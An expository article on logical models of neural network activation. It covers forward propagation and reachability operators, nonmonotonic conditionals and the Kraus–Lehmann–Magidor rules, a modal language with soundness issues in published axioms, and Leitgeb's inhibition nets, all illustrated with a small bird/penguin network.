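# Logical models of which neurons a neural network activates

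## What does it mean to predict which neurons a network will activate?

Neural network semantics is an area of logic and artificial intelligence research that treats a neural network as a model of a formal logic. Its basic objects are sets of neurons. An input activates some of the neurons in a network, and activity spreads along the connections until the network settles with those neurons, and perhaps others, active. A formula can state, for instance, that activating one group of neurons leads the network to activate another. In *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss present this as a foundational theory for neuro-symbolic AI, the field that tries to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. They want to use it to prove facts about how networks behave and to build networks that obey given constraints.

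### Neurons, weights and states

A neural network consists of simple computing units, called neurons, and directed connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. In the simplest networks, a neuron is either active (1) or inactive (0). It becomes active exactly when the weights of its incoming connections from active neurons add up to at least a number called its threshold. A positive weight therefore helps activate the receiving neuron, while a negative weight helps keep it inactive.

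Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, write the rule with a bias instead of a threshold. Neuron i becomes active when

Σⱼ wⱼᵢxⱼ + bᵢ ≥ 0,

where xⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active and 0 if it is not, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from j to i, and bᵢ is the bias, a constant that belongs to neuron i. A threshold of 1 is the same thing as a bias of −1. People rarely choose the weights by hand. A training procedure adjusts them in small steps until the network comes close to the desired output on a collection of examples.

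A network is feed-forward if its connections never form a loop, and recurrent if they do. The neurons of a feed-forward network fall into layers, with an input layer, an output layer and any number of "hidden" layers between them. A recurrent network may never settle on a final set of active neurons. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, describe a recurrent network of two neurons that, whatever state it starts in, ends up alternating forever between both neurons on and both neurons off. Feed-forward networks do not have this problem. Leitgeb, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, states a theorem to this effect for inhibition nets, which have no weights but in which an active neuron can block a connection between two others. A finite inhibition net with no loops and constant input has exactly one stable state, which it reaches from any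 starting state.

A state, here and below, is the set of neurons that are active at a given moment. A network with four on/off neurons has 2⁴ = 16 possible states, from the empty set to the set of all four. Forward propagation is the operator that takes an input state S to the state in which the network settles. Its name is Prop, and its definition has two clauses. A neuron n belongs to Prop(S) if

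- n is already in S, or
- the weights arriving at n from neurons in Prop(S) add up to at least n's threshold.

The second clause defines Prop(S) in terms of itself, but this is not a problem in a feed-forward network. Every neuron that sends a connection to n is in an earlier layer, so one can compute Prop(S) one layer at a time, in a single pass. The first clause keeps the input active throughout. One reason to do this, which Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991) point out in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, is that a network can otherwise settle in a state that drops part of its input.

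Treating neurons as on or off is a simplification, because most networks in use have graded activations. A common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron can still be called on when its output is positive and off when it is zero, but "on" then covers a range of values.

### The bird network

A small example will serve throughout. It has four neurons, named bird, penguin, wings and flies. Every threshold is 1, and a neuron with no active input stays off unless the input itself switches it on. The weights are:

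| From | to wings | to flies |
|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | 0 |
| penguin | 0 | −1 |
| wings | no connection | 1 |

Suppose the input is {bird}. The neuron wings receives 1 from bird and nothing from penguin, which is inactive. Its total is 1, which reaches the threshold, so wings becomes active. The neuron flies then receives 0 from bird and 1 from wings, again a total of 1, and becomes active too. So

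Prop({bird}) = {bird, wings, flies}.

Now switch on penguin as well. The total at wings is 1 + 0 = 1, and wings becomes active as before. At flies the total is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, which falls short of the threshold. So

Prop({bird, penguin}) = {bird, penguin, wings}.

Enlarging the input removed one of the network's results. This could not happen if all the weights were positive, and much of the logic in the following sections is meant to describe networks where it can.

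It is better to think of the neuron penguin as a detector for whatever sets penguins apart from other birds, so that an actual penguin activates both bird and penguin. On its own, penguin activates no other neuron, not even wings, so Prop({penguin}) = {penguin}. Leitgeb does the same in a closely related four-node example, where the set of nodes assigned to "penguin" includes the node for "bird". An inactive flies neuron means only that the network does not represent the animal as able to fly. The network would need a separate representation for "this animal cannot fly". Balkenius and Gärdenfors likewise treat activity as positive information about a feature and inactivity as the lack of such information.

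### Three questions about activation

"Which neurons will this network activate?" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

Running the network on a particular input shows which neurons that input activates. The two calculations above did this, and a computer does the same for a network with billions of weights.

We can also ask which neurons every input of a certain kind activates. Verification addresses such questions by trying to prove that a system has some property on all the inputs that matter. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions and should decide to turn right whenever an intruding aircraft approaches from the left. The intruder could have infinitely many positions and speeds, so no number of test runs can prove that the network always does this.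 The most studied property is robustness, which requires that a small change to an input, such as altering a few pixels, should not change the output. As Albarghouthi notes, nobody can write down a mathematical definition of "correctly recognizes cats", so verifiers aim to prove partial properties like robustness.

In the bird network, a claim about all inputs is still easy to check. Every input that includes bird activates wings, because bird alone supplies the needed total of 1 and the weight from penguin is 0, so no other neuron can prevent this. But not every input that includes bird activates flies, since {bird, penguin} is a counterexample. We could also check both claims by running the network on all eight states that contain bird, but the number of states doubles with every added neuron. A network with 300 on/off input neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with 91 digits.

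The remaining question is why a neuron became active. Running the network on {bird, penguin} shows that wings is active, but not which part of the input was responsible. In a network this small, one can see that bird activated wings and penguin was irrelevant. An explanation of why flies is active on {bird} also has to mention the absence of penguin, because flies is active only as long as penguin is off. Nobody can read such explanations off the weights of a large network, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense attribute the opacity of neural networks to the sheer number of neurons. Explaining an activation is also close to verification, because saying that bird was enough to activate wings means that wings would have become active whatever the other input neurons did, which is again a claim about many inputs.

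For the first of these tasks, logic only provides a way to write down the answer. Anyone who wants to know what {bird, penguin} activates can run the network. Logic is more useful for claims about all inputs and claims about reasons, because these must be stated exactly before anyone can prove or refute them. Logic can also establish laws that hold for an entire class of networks, including networks that nobody has trained yet.

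### Formulas and truth in a network

A formula is an expression built from basic propositions by fixed rules. In ordinary propositional logic, the basic propositions are letters such as A and B, and the symbols that combine them include ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then), so A → B is a formula. An assignment of "true" or "false" to each letter determines whether each formula is true. For example, if A is false and B is true, A → B is true. Logicians call an assignment that makes a formula true a model of that formula. In machine learning, "model" has a separate meaning, a trained network. Both meanings apply in this field because a neural network determines which formulas are true.

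To play this role, a network needs an interpretation, which assigns a set of neurons ⟦φ⟧ to each proposition φ. In the bird network, each basic proposition gets a set with one member, so ⟦bird⟧ = {bird}. A conjunction gets the union of its parts' sets, not their intersection, so ⟦bird ∧ penguin⟧ = {bird, penguin}. Leitgeb motivates the union by treating neurons as detectors of elementary features: if one neuron responds to red things and another to large things, a large red thing activates both.

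The central kind of formula is the defeasible conditional φ ⇒ ψ. It means that when φ is all that is given, the network activates ψ. In symbols,

φ ⇒ ψ is true in the network exactly when Prop(⟦φ⟧) ⊇ ⟦ψ⟧.

As calculated above, bird ⇒ flies is true in the bird network, but bird ∧ penguin ⇒ flies is false. The conditional ⇒ is called defeasible because further input can cancel the result in this way. Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2022), in *The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, suggest reading φ ⇒ ψ as "the network classifies φ as ψ" when the network sorts its inputs into classes. The strict conditional is stronger because it requires the network to activate ψ on every input that includes φ. In the bird network, the strict conditional from bird to wings is true, but the one from bird to flies is false.

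These two conditionals correspond to the questions in the previous section. Since ⟦φ⟧ is a single input state, we can tell whether φ ⇒ ψ is true by running the network once. Checking whether a strict conditional is true is a verification problem.

Logical models of neural networks are as old as artificial neural networks themselves. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) noted that a nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a proposition is either true or false, and matched each neuron to one proposition. They posed two problems that are still central to the field: to calculate the behaviour of any given net, and to find a net that behaves in a specified way. For nets without loops, they showed how to build any logical combination of input signals that is false when all its parts are false. This restriction is equivalent to the rule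 that a neuron with no active input stays off. Later authors moved from single neurons to groups. Balkenius and Gärdenfors treated whole patterns of activity as propositions and gave a four-neuron example in which adding an input removes a conclusion. In *Logical Dynamics of Neural Network Learning*, Schultz Kisby (2024) credits them with the insight that propagation behaves like a defeasible conditional, and credits Leitgeb with proving it in 2001. One advantage of using sets of neurons is that no concept has to depend on a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Finding the right set for a concept in a trained network is a separate and largely empirical problem.

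### Soundness and completeness

The formulas so far describe one network. A law is a formula or rule that holds in every network of some class, regardless of the network's weights or what the propositions stand for. Two standard terms describe how well a list of proposed rules captures the laws.

A list of rules is sound for a class of networks if every network in the class obeys every rule on the list. The rule φ ⇒ φ is sound for all feed-forward on/off networks because the neurons that the input switches on remain on, so Prop(⟦φ⟧) always includes ⟦φ⟧. The rule that lets us conclude φ ∧ ρ ⇒ ψ from φ ⇒ ψ is not sound for this class. The bird network is a counterexample, with bird for φ, flies for ψ and penguin for ρ. The same rule is sound for networks without negative weights, because extra input can never lower a neuron's total in those networks.

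A list of rules is complete if we can derive from it every law that holds throughout the class of networks. A list containing only φ ⇒ φ is sound but incomplete, because we can't derive φ ∧ ψ ⇒ φ from it. That law also holds in every network, because the input for φ ∧ ψ contains the neurons for φ. We can derive it if we add a second rule that lets us replace the right-hand side of a conditional with anything that follows from it in ordinary logic. The first rule gives φ ∧ ψ ⇒ φ ∧ ψ, and the second then gives φ ∧ ψ ⇒ φ.

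Showing that no further gaps remain requires a proof, which usually works by constructing networks. For each conclusion that the rules do not yield, one builds a network in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The bird network does this for the step from bird ⇒ flies to bird ∧ penguin ⇒ flies. Schultz Kisby and colleagues therefore describe checking that a rule is sound as verifying a property of networks, and proving completeness as showing that one can build a network to satisfy any set of constraints from which the rules derive no contradiction.

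## What rules do forward propagation and graph reachability obey?

Forward propagation obeys four laws in every feed-forward on/off network, whatever the weights. All four follow from how activity moves through the layers. Graph reachability is a simpler operator that ignores the weights and follows only the connections. Unlike forward propagation, it is also monotonic, which means that adding to the input never removes anything from the result.

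### Layers and paths

The layer of a neuron is the length of the longest path to it from a neuron with no incoming connections. In the bird network, bird and penguin are in layer 0 and wings is in layer 1. The neuron flies is in layer 2 because the path from bird through wings takes two steps, even though bird also connects directly to flies (with weight 0). Every connection runs from a lower layer to a higher one, so a single pass through the layers computes Prop(S). In layer 0, where neurons have no incoming connections, a neuron belongs to Prop(S) exactly when it belongs to S.

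Reach(S) is the set of all neurons at the end of some path that starts in S. A path may have length zero, so Reach(S) always includes S. The weights play no part, and a connection with weight 0 still counts as a connection. For this reason the two operators can give very different results:

Prop({penguin}) = {penguin}, but Reach({penguin}) = {penguin, wings, flies}.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues require their networks to be "fully connected" in an unusually strong sense: every neuron connects to every neuron in every later layer. The bird network meets this condition. This makes Reach very coarse, because Reach(S) is just S plus every neuron in the layers after S's earliest neuron. They concede that the operator is not very interesting in itself, but include it because they need it to describe learning.

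### Four laws of forward propagation

The following laws hold for all states of a feed-forward on/off network. Leitgeb proved them for inhibition nets, and Schultz Kisby and colleagues extended them to networks with weights.

- Inclusion: S ⊆ Prop(S).
- Idempotence: Prop(Prop(S)) = Prop(S).
- Cumulativity: if S ⊆ T ⊆ Prop(S), then Prop(S) = Prop(T).
- Loop: if S₁ ⊆ Prop(S₀), S₂ ⊆ Prop(S₁), and so on up to Sₖ ⊆ Prop(Sₖ₋₁), and finally S₀ ⊆ Prop(Sₖ), then Prop(S₀), …, Prop(Sₖ) are all the same set.

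Inclusion is immediate, since the definition puts every member of S into Prop(S). The other proofs are short if we first note a fact about the definition. Say that a set X triggers a neuron n if n has incoming connections and the weights from members of X to n add up to at least n's threshold. Then Prop(S) is a set X with the property that

n is in X exactly when n is in S or X triggers n.

It is also the only such set. Any two sets with this property agree on layer 0, where membership depends only on S. If they agree on all layers below a given layer, they trigger the same neurons in that layer and so agree there too.

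To prove cumulativity, suppose S ⊆ T ⊆ Prop(S). We show that Prop(S) has the property above with T in place of S. If n is in Prop(S), then either n is in S, and therefore in T, or Prop(S) triggers n. Conversely, if n is in T, then n is in Prop(S) by assumption, and if Prop(S) triggers n, then n is in Prop(S) by definition. Prop(T) is the only set with this property for T, so Prop(S) = Prop(T). Leitgeb proves cumulativity for inhibition nets in the same way.

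Idempotence follows from cumulativity by choosing T = Prop(S). In the bird network, cumulativity implies that {bird, wings} has the same result as {bird}, because bird already activates wings. Cumulativity does not apply to {bird, penguin}, because penguin is not in Prop({bird}).

We prove Loop layer by layer. Suppose the sets Prop(S₀), …, Prop(Sₖ) agree on all layers below that of a neuron n. Then either all of them trigger n or none does. If all do, n belongs to all of them. If none does, n belongs to Prop(Sᵢ) only if it belongs to Sᵢ. Each Sᵢ is a subset of Prop of the previous state in the loop, so if n belongs to Sᵢ, it belongs to that Prop set and therefore to the previous state. Repeating this step around the loop shows that n belongs to every Sᵢ or to none. The Prop sets therefore agree on n in both cases, and applying the argument to each layer in turn shows that they agree everywhere.

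This proof depends on the network having no loops of connections. Consider three neurons a, b and c in a ring, all with threshold 1. Each sends a weight of 1 to the next neuron and a weight of −1 to the previous one. If the input is {a}, then c receives −1 from a and at most 1 from b, so it stays off. Neuron b then receives 1 from a and becomes active. The network settles in {a, b} from any starting state. By symmetry, the input {b} leads to {b, c} and {c} leads to {c, a}. Each input is part of the previous one's result, and {a} is part of the result of {c}, but the three results differ. Cumulativity still holds for every input on which this network settles.

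### Why added input can remove results

An operator is monotonic if S ⊆ T implies that the result for S is a subset of the result for T. Reach is monotonic because a path that starts in S also starts in any larger set T. It is idempotent because two paths joined end to end form a path. It even satisfies Reach(S ∪ T) = Reach(S) ∪ Reach(T), since every path starts from a single neuron.

Prop is not monotonic, since {bird} activates the flies neuron but {bird, penguin} does not. If the connection from penguin to flies had weight 0 instead of −1, {bird, penguin} would activate all four neurons and this failure of monotonicity would disappear.

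If S ⊆ T, only negative weights can prevent Prop(S) from being a subset of Prop(T). Suppose a network has no negative weights and S ⊆ T. In layer 0, every neuron in Prop(S) is also in Prop(T). If the same is true of all layers below that of a neuron n, then n's total on input T is its total on input S plus some further weights, none of them negative. So if S activates n, T does too. Leitgeb states the corresponding result for inhibition nets without inhibitory connections.

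However, a negative weight does not always make Prop nonmonotonic. If we raised the weight from wings to flies to 2 and left the weight from penguin at −1, flies would still receive 2 − 1 = 1 whenever wings and penguin were both active, so the negative weight would never change an outcome. A negative weight therefore shows only that extra input might cancel a result.

Prop and Reach behave differently on unions, even without negative weights. For example, if a neuron has threshold 2 and receives a weight of 1 from each of two neurons, the combined input activates it, but neither input does alone.

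### Does propagation stay within reach?

Activity travels only along connections, so that Prop(S) ⊆ Reach(S), if every neuron outside S stays off when none of its predecessors is active. The proof is by induction on layers. Take any n in Prop(S). If n is in S, it is in Reach(S). Otherwise, some predecessor m of n is active. By induction, m is in Reach(S), and the connection from m to n puts n in Reach(S) too.

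The condition is also necessary. When the input is empty, a neuron in the lowest layer where the condition fails comes on even though all the neurons below it are off. So Prop(∅) is not empty, although Reach(∅) is.

The definition that Schultz Kisby and colleagues published in 2024 does not guarantee the condition. Their networks share one activation function A, which turns a neuron's total into 0 or 1. They require that A never decreases and that A(t) = 1 for some number t, but not that A(0) = 0. So A can be the function that always returns 1, or one with a threshold of −1. With either function, the empty input activates every neuron above layer 0 if all the weights are zero. With the constant function, this happens whatever the weights are. The four laws of Prop still hold, because their proofs do not depend on the size of the threshold, but Prop(S) ⊆ Reach(S) fails. Requiring A(0) = 0,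 which amounts to a threshold above zero, fixes the definition. The bird network already meets this requirement because its thresholds are 1.

This restriction matters for trained networks, where a neuron with a positive bias fires even when nothing else is active. Leitgeb's inhibition nets handle such neurons with a bias node that is active in every state. A weighted network can do the same, since a neuron that fires when its total input plus b is at least 0 behaves like one with threshold 1 that also receives a weight of b + 1 from an always-active neuron. Prop(S) ⊆ Reach(S) then holds for every state S that contains the always-active neuron, but it is nearly trivial because that neuron has a path to almost every other neuron.

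### Reading a settled network as an inference

Balkenius and Gärdenfors were the first to interpret the settling of a network as nonmonotonic, or defeasible, inference. They used activity levels between 0 and 1 and allowed networks to contain loops. Their "schema" is a list α of activity levels, one for each neuron. A state represents α if every neuron is at least as active as α requires. They hold α in place as the input, let the network settle, and count a schema β as a conclusion from α if the final state represents β. If the only levels are 0 and 1, a schema is a set of neurons, and the definition becomes the condition Prop(⟦φ⟧) ⊇ ⟦ψ⟧ for φ ⇒ ψ.

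Some rules follow at once from this definition. For instance, α is always a conclusion from itself, and if β and γ are both conclusions from α, so is their combination. Cumulativity was harder. Balkenius and Gärdenfors reported that it seemed to hold for almost all networks where their inference relation is defined, but they also found a counterexample. It has four neurons, which we can number 1 to 4:

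- 1 and 4 excite each other with weight 2
- 1 and 2 excite each other with weight 1
- 4 and 3 excite each other with weight 3
- 2 and 3 inhibit each other with weight −10

Given input {1}, neuron 2 activates before activity can reach neuron 3 through neuron 4, and it then blocks neuron 3. Given input {4}, neuron 3 activates first and blocks neuron 2. So 1 activates 4 and 4 activates 1, but the two inputs lead to different conclusions. If cumulativity held, both would give the same result as {1, 4}.

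Balkenius and Gärdenfors attributed the failure to simply adding excitation and inhibition together, which lets a strong inhibitory input lock a neuron off. They simulated networks with "shunting", in which excitation has less effect the closer a neuron is to its maximum, and inhibition has less effect the closer the neuron is to zero. In a shunting version of the same four-neuron network, the sixteen possible on/off inputs led to only four final states, apart from complete inactivity, and the inferences obeyed the rule. The simulations suggested that all shunting networks obey it.

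However, feed-forward on/off networks also add up their inputs, and they all satisfy cumulativity. The cause may instead be that the counterexample has more than one stable state, since the proof above requires a single one. In the on/off version of the counterexample, both {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} are stable under the input {1}, and the order in which neurons come on determines which one the network reaches. Leitgeb shows that cumulativity holds even in inhibition nets with loops, as long as each input concerned has one stable state that the net reaches from every starting point. Leitgeb also notes that the 1991 work stated no formal results of this kind.

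In *How Logic Emerges from the Dynamics of Information*, Gärdenfors argues that what a neural network does can be called inference, but only at one level of description. Individual neurons only pass activation along connections. The inferences appear when someone treats whole patterns of activity as propositions and looks at how the input pattern relates to the final one. On this view, a network and a system of rules need not be rival accounts of reasoning, because both can describe the same machine. Gärdenfors accepts that the result is close to what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described as associations that merely mimic inference. The relation between input and final state obeys the same rules whether or not it is called inference.

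### The rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor

Logicians had meanwhile been asking which rules any reasonable form of defeasible reasoning should obey. The standard answer comes from Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*. They study statements of the form "if α, normally β", using the example of someone who concludes that Tweety the bird flies, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. They characterize such reasoning by the rules it should keep rather than by its lack of monotonicity. Their weakest system, C, contains what they regard as the minimum for a logic. A somewhat stronger system, CL, adds the rule Loop.

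Here φ ⇒ ψ is the network's conditional, and a conjunction is represented by the union of two sets of neurons. The main rules match the laws of Prop as follows.

| Law of Prop | Rule | Instance in the bird network |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Reflexivity: φ ⇒ φ | penguin ⇒ penguin |
| Cumulativity | Cautious monotonicity: from φ ⇒ ψ and φ ⇒ ρ, conclude φ ∧ ψ ⇒ ρ | bird ⇒ wings and bird ⇒ flies, so bird ∧ wings ⇒ flies |
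| Cumulativity | Cut: from φ ⇒ ψ and φ ∧ ψ ⇒ ρ, conclude φ ⇒ ρ | bird ⇒ wings and bird ∧ wings ⇒ flies, so bird ⇒ flies |
| Loop | Loop: from φ₀ ⇒ φ₁, φ₁ ⇒ φ₂, …, φₖ ⇒ φ₀, conclude φ₀ ⇒ φₖ | bird ⇒ bird ∧ wings, bird ∧ wings ⇒ bird ∧ flies and bird ∧ flies ⇒ bird, so bird ⇒ bird ∧ flies |

Cut and cautious monotonicity both follow from cumulativity. If φ ⇒ ψ holds, then adding ⟦ψ⟧ to the input ⟦φ⟧ gives a state between ⟦φ⟧ and Prop(⟦φ⟧). By cumulativity, this state propagates to the same result as ⟦φ⟧, so φ and φ ∧ ψ activate exactly the same neurons. Cautious monotonicity is the rule that conclusions from φ also follow from φ ∧ ψ, and cut is the converse. Kraus and colleagues prove that, in general, the two rules together are equivalent to the principle that adding an expected fact leaves all conclusions unchanged. In a network, switching on a neuron by hand makes no difference if the input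 would have activated it anyway.

System C also has two rules based on ordinary logic. One lets us replace the left-hand side of a conditional with a logically equivalent formula, and the other lets us weaken the right-hand side. For conjunctions, both clearly hold in a network, because the order of the conjuncts does not affect which neurons are in the input, and a result that includes a set of neurons also includes every subset of it.

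Some plausible notions of "normally" violate cut and cautious monotonicity. Kraus and colleagues point out that both rules can fail if φ ⇒ ψ means that the probability of ψ given φ is above some fixed level. Suppose the level is 90%. If 92% of φ-cases are ψ-cases and 92% of those are ρ-cases, as few as about 85% of φ-cases could be ρ-cases, so cut can fail. In an on/off network, confidence doesn't drop from step to step, because a neuron is either in Prop(⟦φ⟧) or not. This property of the network's response does not make the conclusion any more reliable as a claim about birds.

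The instance of Loop in the table also follows from cumulativity, since all three inputs contain bird and lie inside Prop({bird}). The bird network is too small to contain an instance that does not. In general, though, Loop does not follow from the rules of C. Kraus and colleagues show this with an abstract four-state model, and the ring of three neurons above is another counterexample. In their models, a conditional is true if its conclusion holds in all the most preferred states that satisfy its premise, and Loop corresponds to the assumption that preference is a strict partial order, which has no cycles. The proof for networks uses the ordering of neurons into layers in a similar way.

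The list omits some familiar rules, including transitivity, which would let us infer φ ⇒ ρ from φ ⇒ ψ and ψ ⇒ ρ. In the bird network, bird ∧ penguin ⇒ wings and wings ⇒ flies are both true, but bird ∧ penguin ⇒ flies is false. Kraus and colleagues prove that, given the rules of C, transitivity and monotonicity are equivalent, so any network that violates one also violates the other. Chaining together separate tests is therefore an unreliable way to explain a network's behaviour. Even if one pattern activates a second, and the second activates a third when presented alone, the first may not activate the third.

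Another missing rule would let us conclude φ ∨ ψ ⇒ ρ from φ ⇒ ρ and ψ ⇒ ρ, where ∨ means "or". Kraus and colleagues add it to C to get what they consider their central system. Gärdenfors interprets the disjunction of two patterns as the part they have in common, and shows that the rule then fails. In the bird network, for example, the inputs {bird} and {wings} each activate flies, but they have no neuron in common, so their disjunction is the empty input, which activates nothing.

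The rules in the table hold for every feed-forward on/off network, so we can't use them to tell two such networks apart. For example, they hold for both the bird network and a network that represents penguins as flying. Schultz Kisby and colleagues made this point in a 2024 conference talk, where they described sound rules as properties of a whole architecture rather than explanations of what one particular network does.

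### A modal language for both operators

With the conditional ⇒, we can state facts about Prop but not about Reach, and we cannot apply one operator to the result of another. Schultz Kisby and colleagues therefore use a modal language. Modal logics add operators to propositional logic, often in pairs like "necessarily" and "possibly". This language has the pairs K and ⟨K⟩, and T and ⟨T⟩, where ⟨K⟩φ is short for ¬K¬φ and ⟨T⟩φ is short for ¬T¬φ. The suggested readings are "the agent knows φ" for Kφ and "typically φ" for Tφ. A third kind of operator describes learning.

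Every formula denotes a set of neurons:

- ⟦¬φ⟧ contains the neurons that are not in ⟦φ⟧
- ⟦φ ∧ ψ⟧ contains the neurons that are in both ⟦φ⟧ and ⟦ψ⟧
- ⟦⟨K⟩φ⟧ = Reach(⟦φ⟧)
- ⟦⟨T⟩φ⟧ = Prop(⟦φ⟧)

A formula φ denotes a set of neurons, ⟦φ⟧. It is true at each neuron in that set, and true in the network if it is true at every neuron. So φ → ψ is true in the network exactly when ⟦φ⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧. To find ⟦Tφ⟧, we activate every neuron outside ⟦φ⟧, propagate the activation forward, and collect the neurons that remain inactive. The set ⟦Kφ⟧ contains the neurons that cannot be reached from any neuron outside ⟦φ⟧.

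Conjunction is now an intersection, whereas the conditional of the previous sections treated it as a union. This affects how we write the conditional. The statement that Prop(⟦φ⟧) contains ⟦ψ⟧ is the formula ψ → ⟨T⟩φ, but Schultz Kisby and colleagues write it as Tφ → ψ. The two formulas are not equivalent under the definitions above. Let ⟦bird⟧ = {bird} and ⟦flies⟧ = {flies} in the bird network. Then flies → ⟨T⟩bird is true, since Prop({bird}) contains flies. To evaluate T bird, we switch on penguin, wings and flies, which leaves only bird inactive. So T bird denotes {bird}, which is not a subset of {flies}, and T bird → flies is false.

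The printed formula becomes correct if we let Active(φ), the set of neurons that φ switches on, be the neurons outside ⟦φ⟧. Then Active(φ ∧ ψ) is the union of Active(φ) and Active(ψ), as it must be if neurons are feature detectors. Active(Tφ) is Prop(Active(φ)), and Tφ → ψ is true in the network exactly when Prop(Active(φ)) ⊇ Active(ψ). Kisby and colleagues built this reversal into their definitions in a 2022 paper, where a conjunction denotes a union, the always-true formula ⊤ denotes the empty set, and Tφ → ψ means that Prop(⟦φ⟧) contains ⟦ψ⟧.

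### Testing the axioms

Schultz Kisby and colleagues translate the laws of Prop and Reach into axioms for T and K. With active sets as just defined, several of these axioms express the laws correctly. Tφ → φ expresses inclusion for Prop, Tφ → TTφ follows from idempotence, and the matching axioms for K are also sound. Other axioms need an extra assumption or a different form, although the underlying laws about sets of neurons still hold.

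Two of these rules depend on positive thresholds. The first lets us infer Tφ from a proof of φ. A formula that is true at every neuron has an empty active set, so Tφ is true in the network only if Prop(∅) is empty. The second, the axiom Kφ → Tφ, expresses Prop(S) ⊆ Reach(S). Both fail in some networks that the published definition allows, but hold if we require A(0) = 0. The axiom T⊤ in the 2022 paper depends on the same assumption.

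The axiom named after cumulativity is true but too weak. Its printed form is

(φ → ψ) ∧ (Tψ → φ) → (Tφ → ψ).

We can derive this without the second premise, because Tφ → φ and the first premise, φ → ψ, together give Tφ → ψ. Cumulativity should instead let us conclude from both premises that Tφ and Tψ are equivalent, because it means that the two inputs lead to the same final state.

Loop has the opposite problem, since its printed form is too strong. For three formulas it is

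(Tφ₀ → φ₁) ∧ (Tφ₁ → φ₂) ∧ (Tφ₂ → φ₀) → (Tφ₀ → φ₂).

Take a network of two neurons, m and n, with threshold 1 and a connection of weight 1 from m to n. Let ⟦p⟧ = {m} and ⟦q⟧ = {n}, and choose φ₀ = ⊤, φ₁ = ¬p and φ₂ = ¬q. Their active sets are ∅, {m} and {n}. Now look at the neuron n:

- Tφ₀ is true at n, because the empty input leaves n inactive. Since ¬p is also true at n, the first premise is true there.
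- Tφ₁ is false at n, because m activates n. So the second premise is true there.
- The third premise is true everywhere, because φ₀ is.
- The conclusion Tφ₀ → φ₂ is false at n, because Tφ₀ is true there and ¬q is not.

The formula is therefore false at n, so it is not a law of these networks. It compares the premises and the conclusion at one neuron at a time, whereas the law of Loop requires each premise to hold throughout the network. In this example the first premise is false at m, so the law does not apply. If we state Loop as a rule (when all the premises are true throughout the network, so is the conclusion), the earlier proof shows that it is sound. Kisby and colleagues stated it as a rule in 2022. The corrected version of cumulativity must also be a rule, because with ψ = ⊤ and φ = ¬p, both of its premises are true at n, but Tψ is true there and Tφ is false.

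The remaining slip is in the axiom K(φ → ψ) ↔ (Kφ → Kψ), which is sound only from left to right, the direction standard modal logic assumes. The converse fails for the same two neurons when φ is p and ψ is a formula that is false everywhere. Kp is false at n because p is false at n and n reaches itself by a path of length zero, so Kp → Kψ is true at n. But p → ψ is false at m, which has a connection to n, so K(p → ψ) is false at n.

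T does not satisfy even the sound half of this axiom. As Kisby and colleagues note, T(φ ∧ ψ) can differ from Tφ ∧ Tψ in both directions. They differ in one direction when penguin cancels flies, and in the other when a neuron needs two active inputs. K has no such exceptions because Reach treats each member of its input separately.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues say that their list may not be complete, and mention possible interactions between K and T as a difficulty. In fact, some laws are missing for K alone. Its axioms are the usual ones for a relation that is reflexive and transitive, and they would hold just as well in a graph where two neurons have connections to each other. A feed-forward network rules out such cycles, which makes a further formula true at every neuron:

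K(K(φ → Kφ) → φ) → φ.

This formula fails in the graph with two mutually connected neurons when φ is true at only one of them, so the sound axioms for K cannot yield it.

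## Can a network be built to obey any consistent set of rules?

The conditional ⇒ on its own has no missing laws of this kind. In 2001, Leitgeb proved that the rules of CL are complete for feed-forward on/off networks, and the proof includes a method for building a network that obeys a given list of conditionals. A 2003 sequel extends the result to four more systems of rules, each with its own class of networks.

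### Inhibition nets

The proofs use inhibition nets, which have on/off nodes and no weights. An excitatory connection runs from one node to another. An inhibitory connection runs from a node to an excitatory connection and blocks that connection while the node is active. Another connection can still activate the target of a blocked one, whereas a negative weight subtracts from the target's total input. A bias node is active in every state.

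The input stays on throughout, and all nodes update at the same time. At each step, a node is active exactly when

- the input switches it on, or
- some active node has an excitatory connection to it that no active node is blocking.

A net has a cycle if a path leads from a node back to itself. The path may follow excitatory connections, and it may also pass from a blocking node to the target of the connection it blocks. A net without cycles has layers. The lowest layer reaches its final activity after one step, the next after two, and so on. The net therefore always settles in the same state, wherever it starts.

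Leitgeb's second example shows how cycles can prevent this. Besides the bias node, it has three nodes:

- the bias node excites n₂ and n₃, which also excite each other
- n₂ blocks the connection from the bias node to n₃, and n₃ blocks the one from the bias node to n₂
- n₁ blocks both connections between n₂ and n₃

Without further input, n₂ and n₃ become active and then keep each other active. The input {n₁} stops this, and each is then active at the next step exactly when the other is inactive now. If both start inactive, they switch on and off together forever. If only one starts active, nothing changes, so {n₁, n₂} and {n₁, n₃} are both stable states. Leitgeb leaves Prop undefined for any input that does not lead to the same stable state from every starting state.

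### Formulas as patterns of activity

Leitgeb says that a net in state S believes φ if ⟦φ⟧ ⊆ S, and that φ is all it believes if ⟦φ⟧ = S. This definition does not depend on whether nets have beliefs in the ordinary sense. The pattern of the always-true formula ⊤ is {bias}, and the pattern of the always-false formula ⊥ is the set of all nodes. If φ implies ψ, then ⟦φ⟧ must include ⟦ψ⟧, so more specific claims have larger patterns. Leitgeb finds the same arrangement in earlier work on distributed representation, where more general types need fewer units.

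This requirement nearly determines how to represent a conjunction. Since φ ∧ ψ implies both φ and ψ, its pattern must include both of their patterns. If it included anything more, a net could believe φ and believe ψ without believing φ ∧ ψ, so it must be exactly their union. This matches the earlier example of detectors for red things and large things, but the argument does not rely on single neurons detecting features.

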